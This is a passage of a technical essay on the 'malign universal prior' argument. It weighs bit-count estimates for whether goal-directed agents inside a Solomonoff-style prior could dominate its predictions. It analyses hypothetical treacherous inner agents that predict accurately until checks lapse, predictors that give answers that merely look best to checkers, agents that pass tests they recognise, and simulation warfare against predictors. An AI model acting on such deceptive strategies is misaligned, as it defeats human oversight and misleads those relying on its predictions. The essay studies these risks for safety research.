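It follows that this mixture has no universal inner prior of any kind, and that the right data can eliminate each of its components. Take a component Q that never gives a sequence probability zero. By Putnam's construction, there is a computable sequence whose first n symbols get a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ from Q. The mixture also contains the rule that the data follow this sequence, so it gives them at least some fixed positive probability. As n grows, the posterior weight of Q tends to zero. (A component that gives probability zero to some sequence loses all its weight as soon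 as that sequence occurs.)

This difference may matter little in practice. The mixture of computable priors still contains Laplace's prior and countless other learners, including mixtures of all programs that run within some time limit. Any of these may dominate the mixture's predictions for as long as anyone collects data.

### Where one route ends and the other begins

Christiano says there is no sharp distinction between the two routes. Consider a short program that reads a thousand digits from its input, takes them as the bias of a coin, and uses further input bits to toss that coin. If the digits are random, the output follows Laplace's prior, apart from a tiny rounding of the bias. If we fix the 3,300 bits that encode the digits, we get one particular coin. The program and those bits together are both a direct description of the coin and an inner prior followed by the choice of one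 of its hypotheses.

Even the weights can be ambiguous. In a comment on his own post, Lang describes a machine T that uses its first input bit to choose between two other machines, T₀ and T₁. If these produce the semimeasures ν₀ and ν₁, then T produces ν = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁, and

⅓ν + ⅓ν₀ + ⅓ν₁ = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁

On the left, ν₀ has a weight of 1/3 directly and another 1/6 through the inner prior ν. On the right, its entire weight of 1/2 is direct. Lang considers these different priors over hypotheses, but they assign the same probability to every sequence, so no amount of data could tell us which description is correct.

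We can also describe M without inner priors. According to *Universal Learning Theory*, a mixture of deterministic computable sequences is as rich as the mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, up to a constant factor. Each component of the deterministic mixture predicts one fixed sequence and is eliminated at its first mistake, so no component learns. In this description, learning within Laplace's prior is the elimination of many separate programs that begin with the same bits. An inner prior is in this sense a group of programs that we choose to consider together.

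The distinction is still useful once we have fixed a machine and a particular interpreter. We can then add up the weights of all the inputs that begin with the interpreter and print x, and divide by M(x) to get the interpreter's share of the posterior. This share is a definite number, although no program can compute it exactly and we have no strict rule for deciding which programs count as interpreters.

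This share affects how quickly the outer prior learns something new. Suppose the data consist of ten unrelated patterns, each of which takes 1,000 bits to write in the wasteful language and 100 bits in the better one. Using the better language also requires the interpreter, which takes 3,000 bits but has to be written only once.

| Patterns seen so far | All patterns written out directly | Interpreter and patterns |
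|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 bits | 3,100 bits |
| 3 | 3,000 bits | 3,300 bits |
| 4 | 4,000 bits | 3,400 bits |
| 10 | 10,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

During the fourth pattern, the programs that begin with the interpreter come to hold most of the weight. From then on, a new pattern takes about 100 bits under the outer prior instead of 1,000, although it has nothing in common with the earlier ones. In effect, the first few patterns have switched the outer prior to a better language. The same calculation applies to an inner prior that does more than translate, such as a program that works out which hypotheses are plausible before giving them weight.

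## Would reasoning agents inside the prior dominate its predictions?

Christiano expects that, for realistic data and the usual universal priors, inner priors that reason about hypotheses in advance would hold most of the posterior weight. His argument has three premises:

1. Drawing a random program is a poor way to choose a hypothesis, even in a decent programming language.
2. An agent with enough time to think could build a better prior before seeing any data.
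3. Specifying such an agent takes few bits compared with the improbability of the data under the outer prior.

If all three hold by a wide enough margin, the better prior more than pays for the agent, and the indirect route outweighs the direct one. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them. Agents come into the argument because they may have a reason to predict well, such as a wish to influence whoever relies on the predictions. (How much weight they have is a separate question from whether they are dangerous.)

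The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that no program without an agent achieves the same improvement for fewer bits.

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post. Much of the debate since then has taken place on the forum LessWrong, where abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts, the oldest from 2018.

### What thinking in advance can buy

M spreads its weight over programs of every kind, and most of them print sequences that nobody will need to predict. Christiano's simplest example of a better prior starts from "I think, therefore I am". Someone making a prediction knows that they exist and that their choices may matter, so they can drop every hypothesis that fails to explain their existence or makes their choices irrelevant. This removes the overwhelming majority of programs and shifts their weight to the remaining hypotheses.

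Wyeth (2025) points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that Solomonoff induction has no built-in bias toward hypotheses in which the predictor itself runs on a computer. A program for our universe has to specify where in it the data come from, and a location inside a star or a dust cloud gets as much weight as a location on a robot that is equally simple to specify.

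The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point in a review of Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which explains Christiano's argument. A hypothesis about a universe needs "bridge rules" that connect the universe to the predictor's observations. Kosoy argues that agents would dominate the prior's predictions because their programs need fewer bits for these rules. Simulators who care about a particular predictor will start from its point of view, so they don't have to search a whole universe for it.

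A reasoner could also consider which kinds of description are sensible and replace an arbitrary programming language with a better one. Christiano finds this benefit harder to make precise. As with the interpreters, it depends on how badly the outer language suits the data.

### Derivation: when the agents win

We can turn the first benefit into an exact condition. Let D be the part of the outer prior that involves no agents, and let A be the set of sequences of a given length that the agents consider worth predicting. D(A) is the total probability that D gives to these sequences. Suppose that the agents ignore everything outside A but otherwise keep D's relative weights. They then give each sequence x in A the probability D(x)/D(A). If their program has weight w in the outer prior, the two routes contribute

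w · D(x)/D(A) through the agents, and D(x) directly

The ratio is w/D(A), which does not depend on x. The agents dominate the prior's predictions exactly when w is greater than D(A), that is, when specifying them takes fewer bits than restricting to A saves.

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the accounting works. The data are the record of a camera.

| | Direct route | Through the agents |
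|---|---|---|
| Specifying a universe | 300 bits (ours) | 100 bits (theirs) |
| Reading the output from it | 700 bits | 350 bits |
| The agents take up the task | – | 150 bits |
| Choosing our camera among the sequences worth predicting | – | 100 bits |
| Chance events in the data | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Total | 2,000 bits | 1,700 bits |

The agents take 600 bits to specify, which is the sum of the first three entries in their column. Encoding the data requires another 1,100 bits under their prior, compared with 2,000 under the direct route, so the restriction shortens the encoding by 900 bits. The odds in favour of the agents are 2³⁰⁰ to 1, which leaves the direct route with about one part in 10⁹⁰ of the weight.

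These large odds come from a difference of only 15% between two totals. If reading the agents' output took 750 bits instead of 350, the odds would favor the direct route by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. A close result is unlikely either way, because the two totals would have to agree to within seven bits for each route to have at least 1% of the weight.

### Simple universes with agents in them

In Christiano's fuller case, people feed a camera's record to a universal prior and use the predictions to make economically important decisions. This sequence isn't natural from the point of view of physics, because a direct description has to specify how the camera works, how it moves and which of the universe's countless places it occupies. That leaves plenty of room for a shorter description.

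The program for the agents can specify simple physical laws and a starting state, then run them for an enormous time, without containing a design for a mind. M ignores running time, so the long run doesn't reduce the program's weight. Life evolves somewhere, spreads, and comes to control much of the universe. Some of its members work out that their universe is a short program and that its output therefore counts in other people's universal priors. They look for the simplest ways a machine might read bits from their universe, and write their predictions where it would read them.

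Christiano guesses that Turing machines with two to four states could run universes rich enough to contain reasoning agents. A four-state machine with one tape and two symbols has eight rules. Each rule is one of 16 combinations of symbol, direction and next state, which takes 4 bits to specify, so 32 bits are enough for the whole machine.

Xu works through an estimate for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 bytes in one language, which Xu counts as about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for an 8-by-8 starting pattern and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

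The ends of that range are 7,920 bits apart, far more than the difference that decided the invented example. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu's evidence for it is two patterns that are nowhere near intelligent life. One has 10 live cells and can grow forever, and the other has 12 and can copy itself in a variant of the game.

Xu compares this overhead with the data behind an important decision, which he puts at a megabyte or more. That size is roughly a ceiling on what the agents could save, because D(A) is at least D(x), so the saving can't exceed the improbability of the data themselves. The actual saving may be far smaller than the comparison suggests, because a megabyte is the raw size of the data, and much of it may be chance detail that takes the same number of bits to specify by either route.

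Some parts of the saving have rough figures. Agents can concentrate on predictors whose universal machine gives the agents' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also assumes that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10 bits. Christiano mentions a factor of about a quadrillion, or 50 bits, for singling out an important camera from all the other places on Earth. Even if we add these together, they come to only 80 or 90 bits, about the low end of Xu's range for the number of bits the agents require. The rest of the saving would have to come from steps without a figure, such as excluding programs that simulate no universe and universes that contain no observers.

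### Does the agents' share grow with more data?

Christiano argues that the logarithm of the agents' weight does not fall, on average, if the data are drawn at random from q, the agents' distribution over the sequences they want to predict. If their prior weight is w, their posterior weight after data x is w·q(x)/P(x), where P is the outer prior. The expected change in the logarithm is therefore the expected value of log₂ [q(x)/P(x)], which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so is never negative.

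The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agents can compute q and that the data are typical of what they wanted to predict. Their weight may fall on a particular sequence. The gain also has a limit, because no weight can exceed 1. Christiano suggests that, once we set aside programs that print nothing interesting, the agents may start with a weight of one in a million or one in a billion. If they start at one in a billion, they can gain at most 30 bits.

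### What has a proof and what is an estimate?

M provably gives positive weight to every computable universe, including any that contain agents. The wasteful programming language shows that an inner prior can beat the direct route by a huge factor, and the condition that w must exceed D(A) follows from algebra. We don't know whether w exceeds D(A) for an actual camera on an ordinary universal machine. That depends on constants that nobody has measured, and the published figures are guesses.

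| Entry in the accounting | Basis for an estimate | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' universe | Xu's 10 to 1,000 bytes, including the rule for reading its output | Nobody has an example, and life may appear too late |
| Reading the agents' output | A comparison with the cost of finding a camera | The inhabitants can't observe the output |
| Taking up the task | Christiano's guess that enough civilisations would try | The computation is expensive and the reward is uncertain |
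| Choosing our camera | The 80 to 90 bits of savings above | The agents can't compute the prior they need to anticipate |
| The agents' total cost | None | A program without agents might be shorter |

### Could a shorter program do without the agents?

If some property makes a sequence worth predicting, a filter program could test for that property without relying on agents to do so. It would draw universes from the outer prior, keep those in which someone uses the prior for an important decision, and print what that person observes. In the invented example, the filter would save the same 900 bits as the agents. If it took 400 bits to write, its total would be 1,500 bits, and it would outweigh the agents by 2²⁰⁰ to 1. The direct route would still lose, but it would lose to a filter that contains no agent with goals of its own.

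Christiano replies that the filter would be longer than the program for the agents' universe. It would have to describe the outer prior, and he thinks even a simple interpreter takes far more bits than the simplest universes written in the same language. The filter would also have to define an important decision. The agents can work out both for themselves, so their program doesn't have to include either.

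One answer is that this overhead affects both sides. Advanced agents can only live in a universe that supports general computation, and if simple laws can produce life, they might produce a simple filter just as easily. The choice of machine also matters, because M is one of its own inner priors and a designer can give it a codeword of a few bits for running itself. Describing the outer prior would then take very few bits. But the filter would still need a test for importance, and no one has written one, so we can't compare its length with the length of a description of a universe that produces agents.

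### Can the inhabitants control the output?

A machine's output tape is write-only. Nothing printed on it affects the simulated universe, so the inhabitants have no evidence of what the machine prints or when. For every machine that writes a one in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a zero in that situation.

Suppose a machine has ten states, an input tape, two work tapes and two symbols. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it may write a zero, write a one or write nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. Even if the inhabitants knew the laws of their universe perfectly, they would have only a 1 in 3⁸⁰ chance of guessing the rule, which is equivalent to guessing about 127 bits. More intelligence wouldn't help, because they have no information about the rule to reason from.

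Christiano replies that a camera is no easier to read. To print the contents of a hard drive, a machine that runs the laws of physics needs many extra states to find the drive, follow its motion and decode the magnetised spots on its surface. Of the output rules we could add to a universe, the relevant comparison is between the fraction that print one particular camera's record and the fraction that print something the inhabitants can control. In the invented accounting, these fractions are 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ and 2⁻³⁵⁰.

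The inhabitants can do a lot to increase their fraction. They could write the same message with particles of record energy, in clumps of matter the size of stars, or close to the point where their universe began. They could also use many places and encodings at once, so they don't have to rely on a single rule. People who build an ordinary camera do none of this. Christiano concedes that the camera exists earlier in history and has less competition from other conspicuous structures, but he considers both advantages small.

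Xu discusses a related problem, which is that many simple rules start printing at the first step, long before anyone has evolved. Their early output won't match the camera, so those programs lose their weight before the agents can act. The rule must therefore start late. A late start can take few bits to specify, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the start time also has to suit the agents. Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with the worry that pointers to very late times may take too many bits.

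The machine could instead wait for a particular pattern to appear in a particular place. A random 60-bit pattern would turn up by chance about once in 10¹⁸ steps, so the agents might have a long time to think before they wrote it themselves. The direct route also needs bits to specify when the camera starts recording, so only the difference between the two bit counts matters.

A rule that reads a cell at every step would leave the agents no time to compute between symbols. Xu replies that they could compute the whole message first and then send it quickly. If their physics doesn't allow such precise control, they would have to use a slower channel and accept whatever extra bits it requires.

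These replies give good reasons to think a deliberate signal is easier to find than an arbitrary camera, but they don't show that the difference is large enough to offset the other disadvantages.

### Would agents take up the task?

Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in M, but it matters to the agents, because computers that are simulating other universes can't be used for anything else they value. Christiano answers that only a small fraction of civilisations has to make the effort. If one in a thousand does, the indirect route loses only 10 bits. A civilisation could also decide at random, devoting itself to the project with 1% probability, which would lose about 7 bits.

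Sensible agents probably wouldn't behave this way. Someone who gives a project 1% of their concern doesn't normally choose at random, with a 1% chance of devoting themselves entirely to it. Christiano regards randomising as only one option, which the agents would use if nothing better were available. Each such step may use up only a few bits, but the argument needs several steps, and the bits add up.

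The agents also need someone to influence. Xu notes that if everyone distrusts universal priors for this reason, nobody will use them for decisions, and the agents' effort will be wasted. The argument is therefore weakest for data that nobody acts on, such as forgotten weather readings. Agents would have little reason to predict these unless some of them simply enjoy prediction, which Xu considers possible but is less confident about.

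### Can agents anticipate a prior they can't compute?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents live inside a computable universe, so they can't compute M or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a computable approximation. The agents' behaviour affects M, but they can't work out which effects they want, and it isn't clear that they can affect the approximation.

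Simulation also leads to a loop. The agents simulate a universe in which someone runs a predictor, the predictor runs many programs, and one of these is the agents' own universe. Each level must simulate stars and galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, so each copy runs more slowly than the one above it. By the time the agents see someone read their output, that moment is far in their own past.

A practical predictor would also favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to simulate a universe until life evolves before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the people whom the agents can simulate would give it very little weight.

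In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, defenders of the argument replied that the agents don't need exact simulations. A chess program can choose good moves while treating later moves in its search as random. One of ten experts competing to advise a government can guess whom the officials will trust without creating a copy of the government. Kosoy's review also assumes that agents would estimate general statistics about simple universes and their civilisations, since they couldn't work out the details.

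nostalgebraist doubts that we can ignore the errors in such estimates. Some problems in physics change completely when a small term goes from zero to slightly more than zero. The thin layer of slow air along an aircraft's wing is an example, because a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong. If the agents only approximate M, the simulated agents inside their approximation may have to use a cruder one, and so on at each level. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small.

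One commenter suggested using reflective oracles to make the loop consistent. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, and answer randomly where no definite answer would be consistent. Another commenter objected that agents who act on the oracle's predictions might then be able to send only noise. If they always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, for instance, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. But in a problem where only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent, identifying those two still conveys 99 bits. Nobody in the exchange formally modeled the agents' actual situation.

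The agents can predict well without computing M, just as Laplace's prior gains weight on biased coins without reference to M. They need a good guess about which sequences people try to predict, and a rough guess only reduces their lead. If their approximation gives our data 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the ideal calculation would, they lose 100 bits, which would still leave them 200 bits ahead in the invented example. The guesses most at risk are those about which universal machine someone uses and which decisions matter, to which Xu assigned 30 to 40 bits.

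The difficulty is more serious for the agents' motives. If the only people they can foresee use fast approximations, the agents may have no reason to produce the output that would give them weight in M.

### Simulated copies of our world

In a more recent post, Wyeth partly changes his mind. He had rejected the argument because the agents' program also has to locate our planet, so it seemed to include everything in the direct description and more. He now thinks the agents could get most of the location without making the program longer. They care only about places where someone makes decisions, and their universe already contains intelligence, so "a place with intelligent life" is a short description.

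He quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, in which both universes have the same physical laws. In simplified form, the costs are:

- For the real planet: K(laws) + K(our starting state | laws) + K(pointer to the planet)
- For a simulated one: K(laws) + K(their starting state | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The laws cancel out, so if the two starting states are about equally simple, only the pointers can make the programs differ much in length. Dai sees no reason why a pointer to a simulation should be much longer. The simulators' technology adds nothing to the program because it develops by itself from their starting state. Dai supposes that they run a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real planet, so the simulations' total weight is far greater than the planet's.

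In the comments, Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations must have a trillion times the weight of one. If it takes 500 bits to find the place where the simulators keep their copies, and 40 more to pick out one of a trillion copies, all the copies together have about the same weight as a single copy at a place that takes 500 bits to find. More copies would add weight only if they made the place easier to find or gave the program more places to find.

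Wyeth thinks the answer depends on whether the simulators' universe takes more bits to specify than our planet's location in our own universe. He isn't sure, but he doubts that it can take many more. The simulators' universe would also have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have vast computing power to spare, and contain people who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Even then, he doesn't expect it to beat the alternatives by much. He guesses that agents would not be a problem for the universal prior in practice.

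He also expects that simulators who plan to interfere will lose weight over time, because they would interfere at moments that stand out, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Each such moment that passes without interference reduces their weight. Dai answers that the simulators could stop an old simulation and start a new one from the current state of the real planet, so their combined weight need not fall.

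The regret bound limits how long this can work. In the invented example, the direct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify, not counting the bits for chance events. On average, the outer prior can then wrongly give interference a probability of 1/2 or more at most 1,000 times, however often the simulators restart.

One reader of Wyeth's post argued that having a general learner run a program is almost never the shortest way to run it. This is true when the learner and the prior use the same language. The wasteful language is an exception because the learner uses a better one, and Christiano's first two premises amount to a claim that the learner's language is usually better than the prior's.

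The same reader thought that the bounds on prediction error would constrain misbehaving learners. Another replied that inner learners with goals of their own can also predict extremely well, and offered about $400 for a written explanation of how the bounds could exclude them. The reply is right about weight. The bounds limit the mistakes of the whole mixture, and a mixture could satisfy them with nearly all its weight on agents, provided the agents keep predicting accurately.

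## Why does the route matter, and can a better outer prior change it?

If the agents inside a prior keep predicting accurately, it does no harm that they hold most of the weight. Suppose the direct hypothesis gives the next symbol probability p and an inner prior gives it probability q. If the inner prior has a share s of the posterior weight and the direct hypothesis has the rest, the outer prior's prediction is

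(1 − s)·p + s·q

This differs from p by s·(q − p), which is zero when q equals p, even if s is 99.9%. So an interpreter for a better programming language is harmless if the programs it runs make the same predictions as the direct hypothesis.

The route matters when an inner prior with a large share predicts something different from the direct hypothesis. If the inner prior has share s = 0.999 and gives an outcome probability q = 0.01, while the direct hypothesis gives it p = 1, the outer prior gives it only about 1.1%. We can't detect this from the earlier data, because the relative weights of two predictors stay fixed while they agree.

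An inner prior may also lack a property that someone built into the outer language. Xu compares the indirect route to exec, a Python command that runs text as a program. A wordy dialect of Python might have no commands of its own for deleting files, but have one that runs ordinary Python. If the shortest programs for most tasks use that command, the restriction doesn't stop them from deleting files.

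### Two ways an inner prior can go wrong

Christiano's first concern is that an inner prior may generalise badly to questions nobody has tested it on. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanation of his ideas, describes two policies that do equally well on every question people can check. One gives its best estimate of the true answer, and the other gives whatever answer would look best to the people checking. The second may have a shorter description, since it only has to deal with information those people have.

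Suppose the second policy is 50 bits shorter than the first, so it starts with 2⁵⁰ times the weight. If the checkers never make a mistake, the two policies give the same answers to a million checked questions, and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. On a question that nobody can check, the outer prior will then almost certainly give the answer that looks best.

This failure can happen even if nobody wants to mislead us. A program that predicts a thermometer's readings may keep predicting them after the thermometer breaks, although we wanted to know the temperature. Christiano adds that bad generalisation would hurt some agents more than others. An agent that only wants a large bank balance can check the balance, but people who want a policy to leave their grandchildren better off will find it much harder to check whether it does.

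The second concern is that the inner prior may belong to an agent with a goal of its own. Agents with very different goals all have a reason to predict well for now, because accurate predictions keep their weight high and keep people relying on them. Some of these goals may take few bits to specify. An agent loses that reason to be accurate once it concludes that nobody can check its predictions anymore. Christiano calls this treacherous behaviour.

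We can look for the first problem by testing the predictor on new kinds of questions whose answers we know. These tests are much less useful for finding the second, since an agent that recognises a test has a strong incentive to pass it.

### How many errors does the bound allow?

The regret bound limits the total excess loss in bits. If the true source makes an outcome certain and the outer prior gives it a probability of 1%, the excess loss is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A bound of 1000 bits therefore allows about 150 such errors.

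| Probability given to an outcome that was certain | Loss | Errors allowed by 1000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 bits | about 6,580 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 150 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 50 |

The bound doesn't determine when these errors occur or weight them by their stakes. An error counts for the same number of bits whether the prediction is about drizzle or the start of a war.

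Agents may be able to lose far fewer than the full 1,000 bits through errors. In the invented example of the camera, the direct route took 2,000 bits and the route through the agents took 1,700. The outer prior has therefore lost about 1,700 bits on the record so far, while the bound through the direct hypothesis allows 2,000. With this lead of 300 bits, the agents can make 45 errors that each give the actual outcome a probability of 1% before the direct route draws level. With a lead of 30 bits, they could make four.

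The bound therefore removes agents that keep misleading us. But a single misleading prediction may be enough if it persuades someone to do something irreversible, such as handing over control of a government. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that inner agents can wait as long as they like before making a false prediction.

The same commenter mentions predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. Suppose we ask for the predicted result of each of two actions and then choose the one that looks better. The agents can falsely predict that the first would end in disaster without being caught, because we then don't take that action and never find out. The dogmatic prior that stopped AIXI from exploring works in much the same way.

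One way to use the bound as a defence is to let the predictor decline to answer. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggested something similar, and the discussion there compares it to KWIK learning, an existing method in which the learner gives no answer when it is uncertain.

In the simplest case, all hypotheses are deterministic. Suppose the predictor considers only those that start with at least some fraction of the total weight, such as a thousandth. There can be at most 1000 of them. Whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, the predictor requests the true answer, which eliminates at least one. If the true hypothesis is in the initial set, the predictor makes at most 999 requests, and every answer it gives by itself is correct.

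This works only if the true hypothesis starts with a reasonable weight. If its weight is 2⁻³⁰⁰, the threshold has to be just as low, and the limit on the number of questions rises to about 2³⁰⁰. The reader therefore treats giving the true hypothesis a fair weight as a separate problem to solve first. Someone also has to know the answers when the predictor asks, so the method doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

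### Is it a mistake to believe the inner agents?

All this assumes that the direct hypothesis is right and the agents are wrong. Wyeth used to doubt this. He thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility just as seriously, so it makes little sense to call the interference an attack.

Wyeth changed his mind because M has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. The agents gain weight by explaining why the predictor is a physical object in our universe, but this doesn't surprise us because we know that any predictor we build will be one. He compares M's mistake to that of someone who is wrongly surprised to be a thinking creature instead of a rock and concludes that a thinking God must have made them.

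In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that universal priors are not essential to the problem. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. In his scenario, humanity must either fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands, and people ask the oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later.

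By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle thinks that simulations of such moments are easy to run and vastly outnumber the real ones, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also infers that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such simulators would show it a satisfied president if it recommended giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The oracle therefore honestly predicts that giving in will please the president.

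Matolcsi sees two mistakes here, neither of which is a false prediction. The first is that the oracle's situation differs from ours. Simulating an oracle and its inputs takes much less compute than simulating a planet full of people, so a farmer on the border has less reason than the oracle to think he is in a simulation of this kind.

The second mistake, which he considers more important, is that people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one. The chance that this decision is real is only about one in a million, yet in expectation the real consequences still matter a million times more than the simulated ones. We should act as if the decision is real, even though we agree with the oracle that it probably isn't.

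On this account, the main difference between M and the oracle is that the oracle counts simulations, while M weights each one by how briefly a program can specify the universe and the place in it.

*Some problems with making induction benign* points out that weighting predictions by importance requires someone to specify in advance which parts of the universe are important, and that aliens could exploit any mistake. They might give their copies of Earth control over a worthless region that counts as valuable under our measure. A commenter replies that an agent with the right goals would do the weighting itself, without a separate measure. But if the agent learns those goals by watching a human teacher, the aliens can corrupt the goals by influencing its predictions about the teacher.

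Some of Wyeth's readers hoped that a better decision theory would be enough, because an agent could adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another reader objected that the agent has to decide using its beliefs about the world, and that to the agent, malign hypotheses are simply some of those beliefs. This objection seems right for an agent that reasons only from its prior. The policy could still work if the agent's designers built it in beforehand, but they would have to foresee which predictions were attempts at influence.

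Charlie Steiner meant his 2022 post to show that the prior was safe, but he concluded the opposite. He compared two ways of picking out an observer: among all similar observers in our universe, or among everyone in any universe who uses a universal prior. If people in our universe use such a prior only once, for a decision with enormous consequences, the second way takes very few bits and the agents win. They lose this advantage if everyone uses one all the time. The prior is therefore least trustworthy when it is used rarely and for very important decisions. Steiner still regards this as a curiosity, because nobody can compute M and practical approximations leave out programs that they can't run.

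None of these writers denies that agents could earn their weight fairly, by predicting the past data in fewer bits. Whether it is a mistake to believe the agents' predictions about the future depends on whether we have a prior we trust more than M.

### Making the outer prior competitive

Christiano thinks we have a better prior, and that the best remedy is to use it as the outer prior from the start. If the outer prior is already good, an inner prior can improve on it only a little.

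Suppose an inner prior Q costs k bits to specify, so that its weight in the outer prior P is 2⁻ᵏ. After the data x, its share of the posterior is

2⁻ᵏ · Q(x)/P(x) = 2^(G − k)

where G = log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)] is the number of bits by which Q has beaten P. Since a share can't exceed 1, G can't exceed k. To hold even a thousandth of the weight, Q has to gain within about ten bits of its own cost. An outer prior is stable if no cheap inner prior comes that close.

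In the invented example, it takes 600 bits to specify the agents and another 1,100 for them to encode the camera's record. Suppose we improve the rest of the outer prior so that the direct route takes 1,150 bits instead of 2,000. The agents still predict better, but this saves only 50 of the 600 bits needed to specify them, so their share drops to 2⁻⁵⁵⁰. The outer prior can therefore be worse than the best inner prior and still favor the direct route, as long as the gap is smaller than the number of bits needed to specify the agents.

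Any prior P gives a low probability to the sequences on which another prior Q beats it by many bits. If Q beats P by at least g bits on a sequence x, then P(x) is at most 2⁻ᵍ · Q(x). Q's probabilities for all such sequences of a given length sum to at most 1, so P gives the whole set a probability of at most 2⁻ᵍ. Anyone whose real beliefs match P must therefore put the chance that Q will beat P by at least 20 bits at less than one in a million.

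This helps explain Christiano's remark that it seems absurd to infer from our experiences that the world is some agent's dream. He asks why the agent would give the real world a higher probability than we do if our prior is right. When an inner prior gains 600 bits, the most likely explanation is that the outer prior never expressed our beliefs.

The comments on *Some problems with making induction benign* suggest, more concretely, that the designers could let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code in very few bits, so that "the place where this program is running" becomes a short description. The designers could also supply models of physics, or rules that connect the physics to the predictor's observations. In the invented example, it took 700 bits to read the camera's record from our universe. If these additions reduced that to 300, the direct route would take 1,600 bits,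 100 fewer than the route through the agents.

But a predictor that expects to be running somewhere in the universe is vulnerable to a different attack, which the post calls simulation warfare. Aliens could guess the first part of the predictor's data, then build many similar predictors and give each one the same data followed by a message. Most predictors that have seen this data would then belong to aliens, so the message would look like the most probable continuation. The aliens wouldn't need simulations, since a civilisation with many galaxies could use real planets that resemble Earth.

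### Learning a prior from people

A prior that expresses our beliefs would have to come from us, but nobody can write down all of their beliefs. In 2020 Christiano proposed "Learning the prior", a way to get them indirectly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through the mechanics of this proposal.

Suppose we have photographs of dogs labelled by breed, and every husky in them is standing on snow. We want to label new photographs, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it far more plausible that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, even if they had never seen a husky before.

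Christiano's idea is to search for a set of notes Z, written for people to use, instead of fitting a network to the labels directly. The best notes maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes Z. P(y | x, Z) is the probability people would give to the label y for the picture x if they took the notes as true, and the sum runs over the labelled pictures. Suppose the note about snow has a log loss of 100 bits on the labels and the note about wolves has a log loss of 110. If people give the first note a probability of 2⁻³⁰ and the second 2⁻¹⁰, the totals are 100 + 30 = 130 bits and 110 + 10 = 120 bits, so the note about wolves scores better.

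Neural networks still label most of the new photographs, because people can't look at every one. People use the notes to label a random sample, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network only has to fill in answers between examples from the same collection. The harder step, from dogs on snow to dogs on grass, depends on the notes and on people's judgement.

For difficult subjects, the notes would need to be enormous. The explainer's example is someone who can consult Wikipedia for hours before answering each question. To do better, Christiano considered notes as long as a library, or so long that only another network could represent them, unpacking them a small part at a time. Nobody could read all of such notes, and it is unclear how people could judge whether they are plausible as a whole. We can't simply multiply the probabilities of the separate claims, because ten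 thousand claims may each be plausible while contradicting one another.

The method also has to compete with ordinary training. Searching through long texts may be much harder than fitting a network, and people who skip the search would get their predictions sooner. In 2020, Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve the technical problems. About a year later, he had moved away from having a second network write out everything the first one knows, and he thought the notes would need to resemble the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that the notes would probably end up being a network's weights. In that case, someone would have to make the weights intelligible to people, which is itself a large unsolved problem.

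Beth Barnes, who also worked on the proposal, said in an interview that the direction seemed right but nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

Random samples don't fully protect against the second concern either. Suppose a network is trained on N examples and then answers 10N questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, but about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepts that his method guarantees only average quality and that very rare failures need a separate solution, but he claims that people using it would at least know what a good answer looked like.

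### Charging for running time

Another remedy is to use a speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Speed priors seem well suited to excluding agents that evolve for billions of years before they output anything.

How well they do this depends on the penalty. A simple penalty deducts one bit for every doubling of the running time. A program that takes 10⁶⁰ steps then loses only about 199 bits, less than the agents' 300-bit lead in the invented example. The direct route would lose a similar amount if it also had to simulate a universe.

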